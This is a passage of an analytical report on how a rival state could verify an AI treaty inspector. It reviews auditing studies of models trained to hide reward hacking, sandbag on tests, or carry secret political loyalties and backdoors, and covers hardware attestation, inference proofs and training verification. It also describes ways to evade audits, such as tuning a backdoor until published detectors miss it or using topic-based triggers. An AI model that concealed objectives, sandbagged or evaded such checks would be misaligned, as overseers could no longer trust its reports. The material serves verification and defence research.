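In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025. Their model exploited flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and they had trained it further to conceal this. They gave the investigating teams different kinds of access. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger, summarising the same work, write that tools that break a model's internal activity into interpretable features could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions.

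A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

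With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It uses a second AI to write many document openings, which the suspect model continues outside its usual chat format. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest models to audit, the success rate averaged 22% across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

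In one example close to B's problem, the researchers trained a model to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the agent had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. From this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

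Detection rates like these can be put into the earlier calculation, where B has ruled out accidental dishonesty, is 62.5% sure that the inspector is honest and needs to be about 88% sure. Doing so assumes that the search never flags an honest model and would find A's backdoor as often as it found the researchers' planted behaviours. Both assumptions are generous, especially for the agent, which makes ten guesses about every model, even an honest one.

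| Search | Planted behaviours found | B's belief in honesty if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent, hardest models, average of all tools | 22% | 68% |
| AI agent, ordinary chat | 35.5% | 72% |
| AI agent, best tool | 58% | 80% |
| What B needs | 77% | 88% |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output backdoors only | 88% | 93% |

Only the scanner clears the bar, and only for a kind of backdoor that a careful builder could avoid.

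Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to be loyal to a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage that would help the politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to produce it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. They then tried five ways of questioning the models, 30 times each, giving the auditor different amounts of information. An auditor who did not know who the politician was found nothing, even when told what situation triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew who the politician was, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. It succeeded in at most about 3% of attempts on versions trained with the loyalty examples diluted among ordinary ones.

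As a rival, B has an advantage over this auditor because it already suspects whom the inspector would serve. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could test every combination of possible principal and possible condition, at perhaps 20 conversations each, but that the total soon becomes impractical. Testing 50 suspects and 1,000 conditions would take a million conversations. B has one suspect, so it would need 20,000. Even a 17% success rate would probably produce a hit within 30 attempts.

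Auditors have difficulty telling a hidden loyalty from a model's ordinary behaviour. When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the condition, the trained models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. Comparing results across politicians helped. In a separate test on one model, the success rate was 18% for the politician it was trained to favour and 4% to 8% for four others. B could similarly check whether the inspector treats A better than it treats other countries in the same position.

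False alarms were a worse problem in a game run by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations. The game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), tested for sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but could have harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the investigating team had classified one model correctly. It had flagged all three benign models and one of the sandbagging ones, and had cleared the other. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it had two of the five right.

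Five models and one team are too few to give reliable rates, but the game resembled B's situation more closely than most tests do, because somebody was trying to fool the investigators. In an earlier practice round with only token concealment, the same kinds of questioning had mostly worked. A state that wanted to discredit the process could also give an honest model suspicious habits and let B make an accusation that A could disprove.

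### What weights and data add to questions

The evidence is mixed on whether B would do much better if A handed over the weights. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped on the easier models, but less than the best questioning tools did. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. When one tool altered the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

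Probes look more promising for the narrower task of detecting known triggers. Reese and colleagues report a study of 40 backdoored language models in which researchers trained a probe for each trigger. The researchers measured the chance that a probe would score a random input that set off the backdoor above a random input that did not. Guessing would give 50%, and the median was 99.3%. The average was lower, at 86.5%, for backdoors trained so that the bad output could appear anywhere after the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in two small models whose trigger makes them switch from English to French or German.

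In both studies the researchers knew the trigger. B would not know it, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 99% even when their makers had built them from general contrasts with no trace of the trigger. Such a probe detects when a model is about to misbehave. It could not clear the inspector in advance, so B would have to keep it attached for as long as the agreement lasted. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody has established whether the result holds for models trained to defeat such probes. In the sandbagging game, one team planted distracting habits that caused the other team's probes to raise false alarms.

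Inspecting the training data gave the clearest results for secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data carried the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 3.1%, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. They argue that finding even one planted conversation is enough to start an investigation.

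The method would be harder to use on A's records. If 300 documents in a billion carried the loyalty, a random sample of a million would have only a 26% chance of including one, so B would have to screen everything. In the 3.1% test, the AI reader gave its highest rating to two of roughly 97 innocent conversations. At that rate, which is very uncertain, a billion documents would produce about 20 million false alarms. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks harmless to such a reader. B would also need to check that the records were complete, perhaps by retraining the model from them.

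### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggested that researchers might find ways to stop a hidden disposition from controlling the model without locating it. He mentioned additional training and majority voting. This would suit B, because B would not have to identify the trigger or prove that A had planted one.

B could train the inspector further on honest behaviour to try to remove any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors survive this kind of training. In an experiment published in 2024 and summarised by Lamerton and Roger, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in language models can persist through safety training, and that training against bad behaviour can hide a backdoor without removing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialised training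 has had some success even when the trigger is unknown. TrojAI concluded that removal can reduce the danger, but that defenders still can't be certain a model is clean.

The most encouraging result comes from the sandbagging game, where Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training also improved some benign models, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Training on other kinds of test did not work. B would therefore need example cases, with correct answers, in which A is cheating and the records reveal it. B could invent some, with fictional data centres and doctored electricity bills, but would not know whether they resembled the real trigger closely enough. A would also object, because B could use the extra training to plant its own backdoor.

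Cutting out part of the model has a similar weakness. *LLM Forensics* suppressed the language switch by disabling certain internal features, but the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. The experimenters had also chosen the triggers themselves. Without knowing the trigger, B would struggle to decide what to remove.

B could instead have a simple program reword every document before the inspector reads it. That should break a trigger that depends on an exact string of characters. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger, in other positions, also set off the backdoors it tested. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that consist of a topic, a meaning, a writing style or a sentence structure. If the inspector lies whenever a document is about A's largest data centre, any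 faithful rewording will preserve the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adding random noise to the input, a mathematical analogue of rewording it. The noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker changes the input to activate it. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, and adding enough noise to defeat that change may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

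Hiding which country the records belong to would address the loyalty more directly. One of Shulman's proposed reasoning rules for AI systems was to consider what they would conclude if the interested parties were swapped. B could apply this rule from outside by submitting the same records twice, once with the countries' names swapped, and comparing the verdicts. A rigged inspector would then have to recognise A's facilities from the details. It might do so from the climate, the grid frequency or the make of the chips. Removing all such clues could also remove evidence the inspector needs.

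Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that for some tasks, where the correct answers have the right mathematical structure, a user can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. For example, suppose a model should multiply any number by a fixed amount, and B wants the answer for 500 but fears that 500 is a trigger. B picks a random number, say 8,317, asks the model about 8,317 and 8,817, and subtracts the first answer from the second. The difference is the answer for 500, and the builder could not have predicted either question. Whether A has broken a treaty cannot be calculated this way, so the method protects at most parts of an inspector's arithmetic.

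Majority voting is the least tested of these ideas, and Shulman mentioned it only as a possibility. Suppose three inspectors each have an independent 10% chance of being rigged in A's favour. The chance that at least two are rigged is then 2.8%. If the three are versions of one model from A, a single backdoor could be in all of them, which would leave the chance at 10%. Voting is therefore worth little to B unless the inspectors come from builders that A could not have influenced.

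### What an empty search tells B

If B finds a trigger, B can type it in front of witnesses and let them watch the inspector change its answer. A search that finds nothing gives B no comparable demonstration, and its value as evidence depends on how often the same search would have found a backdoor made by A. The published detection rates come from models that researchers altered for experiments, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such narrow alterations may be easier to find than problems spread more widely through a model. A could also test its backdoor against every published detector before the handover and keep changing the backdoor until none of them found it.

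B can partly measure how well it finds backdoors. If it has the weights, one group of its experts can plant backdoors in copies of the inspector while another group hunts for them. If the hunters found 20 out of 20, B could be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 14% of backdoors of that sort. If they then found nothing in the real inspector, B could be at least 92% sure that the inspector was honest, which is above the level B needs. But the 14% applies only to the sorts of backdoor that B's experts thought of planting. If A has invented another sort, the hunters might miss it every time, and B couldn't learn this from the trial. To show that there is no backdoor at all, B would need an argument that covers every possible input, or reliable knowledge of everything that went into the model.

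## Showing that the tested model is the one answering

Even if B's experts examined the inspector's weights in March and found nothing wrong, B cannot tell which model wrote the report it receives in June. A might have switched permanently to another model, or it might use the examined one only for questions that look like tests. *SVIP* (2024) describes a commercial version of the second tactic, in which a provider runs the advertised model on prompts it recognises from well-known benchmarks and a different model on everything else.

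### From the weights to the delivered answer

B can start by computing a hash of the weights it examined, the same kind of short digital fingerprint that it could use to commit itself to secret test questions. The hash function, the procedure that computes it, is public. Changing a single weight changes the whole hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the weights, so A can publish it safely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using several hash functions in parallel, so that anyone trying to make a different file that passes as the original would have to match all of the hashes.

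A hash identifies one exact file. Operators often round the weights to save memory, and the rounded copy has a different hash even if it gives nearly the same answers. B therefore has to examine the version that A will run.

The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions. As *TOPLOC* (2025) points out, a provider can secretly put its own instructions before every question. A could add a line telling the inspector to treat missing meter readings as routine. B therefore needs a record of more than the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists what it would include: the number format, the hidden instructions, the program that splits text into tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the rules for choosing each token and for stopping. A can put all of this and the hash of the weights in one file, then publish the hash of that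 file.

The rule for choosing tokens matters because models usually pick each token partly at random. Suppose A is cheating and the honest inspector reports the cheating 90% of the time. If A can run the inspector 20 times and choose which report to send, A has an 88% chance of getting at least one "compliant" report. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, in a way that A does not control.

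The rule for when the model stops writing can matter just as much. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one recent system for proving that an answer came from a particular model would accept a reply that somebody had cut short. For example, it would accept "Sites 1 to 40 comply" even if the model had gone on to write that site 41 did not.

B also has to know that the hardware runs the software correctly, since a rigged chip could return a different result for one specific input. B needs a hash of the documents the inspector read and a digital signature on the report, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If A holds the key, the signature proves only that A sent the report, so the key has to be kept where A cannot access it.

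### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips contain such a key. When the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads, and the chip signs them. B checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the software its experts examined. If that software also hashes the weights, B learns which model is running. This signed statement is called an attestation, and B can check it remotely. Confidential computing adds encryption, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what the chip is processing.

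Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, already offers attestation on its recent chips. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, where the parties inspected one another's code and then ran it on data they kept private. Attestation probably has the lowest overhead of the three ways to identify a model. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips can run with attestation in large clusters at close to normal speed. They call for more research on the actual overhead.

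B must trust that the chip's manufacturer has not kept a copy of the key, and that A cannot extract the key from the chip even though the machine is in A's own building. If A extracts the key, it can sign a statement that the examined model is running while it runs another. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart share this doubt about existing chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

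An attestation also describes what the machine loaded, which A might find a way to change afterwards. Harack and colleagues propose adding a timed challenge. At an unpredictable moment, B would send a problem that a machine can solve within about 50 milliseconds only if it already has the right weights in memory, because loading them from storage would take seconds. B would challenge all of A's declared chips at once, so that one machine with the right weights could not answer for the others. A stolen key would not help A pass. However, nobody has yet designed a suitable problem.

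### Re-running the answers

B can rely less on the chip's key if a machine it trusts recomputes some of the answers. A keeps each question, seed and answer, B picks some of them, and the machine runs the tested model on the same questions with the same seeds. If A used the tested model, the answers should match.

A model often gives different answers to the same question, even when it is set to always pick the likeliest token. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of addition inside a real chip depends on its design, its software and how many other questions it is handling at that moment. The resulting differences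 are tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything written after that token can then change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model with this setting produced 80 different answers to the same question.

Karvonen and colleagues get around this by comparing one token at a time. At each point in A's answer, the checking machine reads A's actual text so far and works out which token it would have chosen next with the same seed. Because it always continues from A's text, an early difference does not affect later comparisons. More than 98% of tokens match when both sides run the same model. Where they differ, the method measures how far A's token was from being chosen. A small gap is probably due to rounding, but a token that the model would hardly ever have picked is suspicious. With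 300 tokens, the test could distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits each. Checking also takes less computing time than writing the answer, because a model can read a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

The comparison gets harder when A may use several kinds of chip. When the researchers accepted honest results from two Nvidia models, the A100 and the H200, the range of innocent differences widened, and for one AI model they could no longer easily detect a slight increase in the randomness of its choices. Even a 2% allowance is uncomfortable for B, because it amounts to about six tokens in a 300-token report, and changing "compliant" to "violation" may take only one or two. The method should catch such a change if the inspector's original verdict was much more probable than the alternative, but not if the two were almost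 equally likely.

An inspector can avoid most of this trouble. Software now exists that always adds numbers in the same order, so if A and B agree on one type of chip and one version of the program, they can demand an exact match. That would be too restrictive for a company serving millions of customers, but not for a system that writes a few reports a year. With so few reports, B should also re-run every verdict rather than a random sample, because re-running one in ten would give it only a 10% chance of catching A if A swapped the model for a single verdict.

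In another method, A hands over a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer, and a checker compares it with the activity from its own run. Karvonen and colleagues can detect 4-bit rounding from two tokens this way. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that matching activity does not show that the model wrote the text. A could write the answer itself, feed it through the examined model and submit the resulting activity. Checking whether the model would have chosen each token under an agreed random seed would catch this, because the model would not have chosen most of A's words.

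Whichever comparison B uses, the checking machine needs the weights and the full text of the questions. If the model is open-weight, B can download it and run the check on its own machines. If the model is secret, A will not want to send B the weights, and B will not accept a check run on A's machines. Cankaya makes this point in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, when discussing a tool that checks whether companies are faithfully serving the open-weight model Kimi. He writes that checking proprietary models would require attestation from either a third party or the hardware.

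### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets B check which model produced an answer without seeing the weights or trusting A's hardware. A first commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. With each answer, A sends a proof that the committed model produced that text from the question, and B checks the proof on its own computer.

This works because a model mostly multiplies and adds, so claims about it can take the form "this enormous sum equals this number". *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual way to check such a claim. B sends a random number, and A's reply turns the claim into one about a sum half as long. They repeat this until one term is left, which B can check against the commitment. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. If the original total was wrong, A would need extraordinary luck with B's random numbers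 to end with a true claim. In practice, A can derive the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so B need not take part. A zero-knowledge proof also hides everything except the fact that the claim is true, which lets A keep its weights secret.

The drawback is the cost to A, though this has fallen quickly.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
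| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 44 | 141 MB | Solberg |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights | 53 | 5 to 8 MB | Xia and colleagues, from the vendor's blog |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | 111 | 19 MB | Solberg |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table is only a rough comparison. By default, each proof from Anthropic's FlashProve covers a single token. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. Producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the inspector had to read ten million tokens of records in pieces of that size, the proofs would cost about $160, a negligible amount for a government.

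The main limitation for B is that the proof covers only a converted version of the model. These systems prove whole-number arithmetic, so A has to convert the model to use only whole numbers. In one of Solberg's tests, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics after conversion, so the converted models are still competent. But B would have to carry out its whole search for backdoors on the converted model.

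Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge either. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic verified the protocol's security proofs by computer but only tested the programs that carry it out. B should write its own checking program, which it can do without A's help if the protocol is public.

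Faster methods check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method takes a few milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a model of 7 billion weights. The method is faster because A commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those along particular paths through the network. Song's method also checks only a sample, and it does not require converting the model to whole numbers. At its default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This check may be enough to stop a company from saving money with a cheaper model, but it does not help B, which cares about one word.

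With a full proof, B only has to trust some well-studied mathematics and its own software. But if the committed model has a backdoor, A can still give a valid proof that this model wrote a false report. Researchers are also working on proofs of how a model was trained, which might eventually help with backdoors.

### Who made the chips

Attestation and re-running both depend on chips, and neither side has much reason to trust the other's. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, called in Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include location tracking, and that American experts had claimed the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical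 evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Nvidia could not have proved this even if it were true. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Nvidia could hand over its designs, but these are among its most valuable secrets, and nobody has a way to show that a finished chip matches its design or that two chips are identical. The dispute also shows why building inspection tools into chips is politically difficult. Researchers have proposed verifying AI agreements with chips that report their location or stop working without a licence, and these functions are close to the ones that alarmed the regulator.

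The two governments could jointly build simpler chips in older factories, much as American and Soviet teams once worked together on instruments for nuclear inspections. Harack and colleagues think older designs are easier to check and would be good enough for much of the monitoring equipment, though too slow to run a large model. Cankaya reports that about 40 researchers at a workshop mostly agreed on a basic design that does not rely on either side's chips being trustworthy. One side declares what its machines have done, and the other checks the declaration with add-on devices in the data centre and a separate group of computers that can send out very little information.

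Whole-number models should give exactly the same answer on any chip that works correctly, so A could run the inspector on American chips, B could run it on Chinese ones, and they could compare the reports letter by letter. Each side would have to trust only its own hardware. But B's chips would hold A's weights, and A would worry about B copying them.

### A data centre that both sides control

The Oxford and MIRI reports both propose a place where this could happen safely. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in a neutral country that both sides inspect, guard and monitor. Nothing goes in or out unless both agree. It might have no outside network connection, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if somebody attacked the building. If human assessors worked inside, they could send out a single yes or no for each judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides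 can see from a distance.

In these proposals, A would usually do its ordinary computing outside the centre and use the centre afterwards to prove what it had done. A's machines would hash their data as they worked. Later, A would bring some of the data to the centre, where the hashes would confirm that it was the original and B's tests could run on it without B seeing it. Scher and Thiergart would use a mutually trusted centre to repeat part of the work that a country has declared.

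An AI inspector that writes four reports a year could run entirely in a sealed room. Both sides would watch technicians load the weights, compare the hash with the one from March and seal the room. This deals with swapped models, altered instructions and doctored answers without a special proof or a converted model. A would not have to show B the weights during operation, but B's experts would still have needed access to them for their earlier examination.

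The building would need extraordinary security because it would contain A's model and both countries' confidential records. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once but say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They add that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". However, a room with enough machines for one inspector should be much easier to defend than a centre that has to repeat a large share of a country's AI work.

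### Taking devices apart

The neutral centre still needs a supply of chips. If A supplies them, B can ask for more than the centre needs and take some apart. Suppose A delivers ten devices, five of them rigged, and the two sides choose five at random to dismantle. Only one of the 252 possible selections consists of the five clean devices, so A has a 1 in 252 chance of avoiding detection. A can improve its odds by rigging fewer devices.

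| Rigged devices among ten | Chance that the five dismantled are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

The method therefore works well only if A needs many rigged devices. The two sides can arrange this by running the inspector on all five remaining devices and accepting the answer that at least three of them give. To control the result, A would then need three rigged devices to escape the draw, and its best chance of achieving this without B finding a rigged device is 1 in 12. Voting does not stop a single rigged device from leaking data, though. Harack and colleagues warn that random inspection does not protect against attacks that need only one bad chip, such as a chip that lets an outsider into the protected part of the system.

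B must also be able to recognise a rigged device when it opens one. The known technique is to photograph the top layer of a chip under a scanning microscope, strip that layer off and repeat. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether this is feasible for the most advanced chips. Even if it is, a small alteration among billions of transistors might go unnoticed, which is another reason to use simpler chips where possible.

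Selecting copies of a model at random doesn't help B find a backdoor in the weights. Chips can be rigged individually, but every copy of a model has the same weights, and so any backdoor is in all of them. If B examined five copies out of ten, it would learn no more than it could from one. The identical hash that assures B it has the right model also means that no copy is free of a backdoor the others have.

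### Honest answers from forged records

Forged electricity records would still lead an honest inspector to report compliance, even if it is the model B examined, it runs on clean chips in a neutral building and its report reaches B unaltered. A hash of the records shows that nobody changed them after A submitted them, but not that they were true. Song explicitly says the proof does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

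In the first example, B thought it 60% likely that A was complying and needed to be 90% sure, and an honest inspector was right 95% of the time. Suppose B now trusts the inspector completely but thinks a cheating A would have a 20% chance of getting forged records past it. If the forgery succeeded, the inspector would be as likely to give A a good report as it would a compliant country. The chance that a cheating A receives a good report rises from 5% to 23%, and B's confidence in A after a good report falls from 97% to 86%. To be 90% sure, B would have to believe that A's chance of a successful forgery was at most about 12%.

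B can make forgery harder by collecting some of the data itself. For example, it could install sealed meters at A's power stations that sign their own readings, and the inspector could compare these readings with the bills A submits. A might then run an unmetered cable to the data centre, so B would want to inspect the wiring too. Harack and colleagues suggest that information about a country's electricity grid could reveal undeclared data centres. They caution that power readings, even detailed ones from inside a data centre, cannot yet reliably show what the computers are doing. A could therefore train a forbidden model at a large site it has declared as an ordinary commercial service, and the inspector would need other evidence to find out.

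## What open weights, data and training code let a rival check

How much B gains from knowing that the tested model is the one answering depends on how good the tests were. B can test a model far more thoroughly if A discloses how it made the model, and A can choose among several levels of disclosure.

### Degrees of openness

| What A discloses | What B can do | What B still cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
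| Access through an interface | Question the model | Almost anything about how it works |
| Weights | Run, study and modify the model on B's own machines | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Weights and training data | Search the data for planted documents | Whether A left any out |
| Weights, data, code and training records | Repeat the training and compare the results | Whether the disclosed material contains a flaw that B missed |

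With the weights, B can reuse its secret questions as often as it likes, because A cannot record them. B can also attach probes and run the trials with planted backdoors described earlier. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes published weights as only the final product of a complicated process and says they are not enough for many kinds of research.

B can use the training data to trace where a behaviour came from. Searching training data was the most successful way of finding secret loyalties in the experiments described earlier, as long as the searcher had all of it. B can narrow the search by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, for favouritism towards A. If the favouritism first appears between the 40th and 41st checkpoints, B can start with the documents A used in that interval.

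### Apertus and Olmo

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training records. Switzerland's Apertus is one of the largest. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* lists the training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles as documented and reproducible. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that version 1.5, released in July 2026, also handles images and sound and can take in 262,144 tokens at once.

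Some users of Apertus already do work that resembles parts of an inspector's job. The canton of Ticino runs it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament for changes and inconsistencies in what politicians have said.

The Olmo models come from Ai2, an American non-profit institute. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a flagship model with 32 billion weights, released with every stage, checkpoint and piece of data that went into it. Users can trace the model's written reasoning back to its training data. Ai2's newest release, *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), presents five much smaller models, of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with checkpoints and training code, for researchers with modest computing power. These are base models, which continue a text but have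 not been trained further to be useful assistants.

These models trail the best closed ones. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times but says weaknesses on key tasks still limit how well it can compete. The developers compare their models with other open ones. The Swiss team calls Apertus competitive with leading open models of the same size, and *Olmo 3* claims that its base model beats all other fully open base models.

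### Retraining from scratch

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin proposed that both rivals inspect all the data and every reward used to train the model. Each could then train the model from scratch and confirm that the same weights came out, much as programmers can compile published source code and check that they get the same program.

An exact match would show B that A had not trained the model on undisclosed documents or edited the weights afterwards, but the disclosed documents could still be harmful. If 300 of them train the model to protect A, B's copy will also learn to protect A, and the weights will still match.

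Shulman thought this too optimistic, given the history of planted flaws in open-source software. A famous example is the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding it. Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the tool, but the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release. Anyone who had rebuilt the package from the repository and compared it with the release could have spotted the extra instructions, but not the disguised files, which were the same in both places.

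B can roughly estimate how much a match should raise its confidence. In the earlier example, B had ruled out an accident and was 62.5% sure that the inspector was honest. Suppose half of B's remaining suspicion is about secret data or edited weights, and the other half is about something harmful in the disclosed data. An exact match removes the first half and raises B's confidence to about 77%. To reach the 88% it needs, B must then search the disclosed data with a method that finds a planted loyalty about 55% of the time. Without the match, B needed a method that would detect any kind of rigging 77% of the time.

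Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor through the kind of slip that Shulman hopes fuller records would expose. He noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long, and investigated. Evidence can come from people as well as documents, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking claims about how a country develops its models. An open project makes it easier to know whom to interview. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), for example, names the team behind the first version and lists who contributed what in an appendix.

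### Why the weights may not match

The rounding differences that can change a model's answers also occur in training, where they build up. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny discrepancy early on can lead to a different model.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained small models on three types of Nvidia chip. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types did not, even with the same software, data order and random seed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, say that hardware noise prevents any two runs from ending with exactly the same weights. The disagreement may be partly about scale, since Srivastava and colleagues left training across multiple machines for future work.

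If A trained the inspector on American chips and B repeats the training on Chinese ones, the results could differ even if A altered nothing. B could accept small differences, but then A could hide a small alteration among them.

### Proofs of training

Choi and colleagues look for a way to check A's account without repeating the whole run. A gives B a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and B then applies several tests.

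One test relies on models being unusually good at predicting text they were just trained on. If A says it trained on certain documents between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them noticeably better than the earlier one. B needs to test only about 1% of the documents. Invented checkpoints usually fail because they weren't trained on those documents.

Another rule stops A from inventing an innocent-looking training history for a rigged model. A must calculate its random seed from a hash of the entire dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If A later removes even one document from the list, the seed and the order change, so the checkpoints no longer match the claimed history.

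B can also retrain the model between two checkpoints and see whether it ends up close to the second one. In the researchers' trials, this caught additions of 5% from a different kind of data. The prediction test had missed them because B cannot test documents it doesn't know about. But retraining takes a lot of compute, so B would do it for only a few intervals. If the transcript has 1,000 intervals, A added its 300 documents in one, and B retrains 20 at random, B has a 2% chance of including the right one. Even if B does, so few documents might change the weights by less than B's tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody can list that data in advance.

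Srivastava and colleagues instead try to make the weights match exactly. A trains with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds the results as it goes. This removes most differences between chips. The rest arise when a number falls almost halfway between two rounded values. If A's chip calculates 2.4999 and B's calculates 2.5001, A rounds down to 2 and B rounds up to 3. A therefore keeps a log of how it rounded the close cases, and B copies those choices. With this log, all three types of chip produced identical weights.

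Exact matching also lets the two sides settle a dispute. Each hashes its weights at every training step. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 18,000 steps, they find the first step on which they disagree after about 15 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can repeat that one step and see who is wrong. B could no longer leave the agreement just by claiming its retraining had failed.

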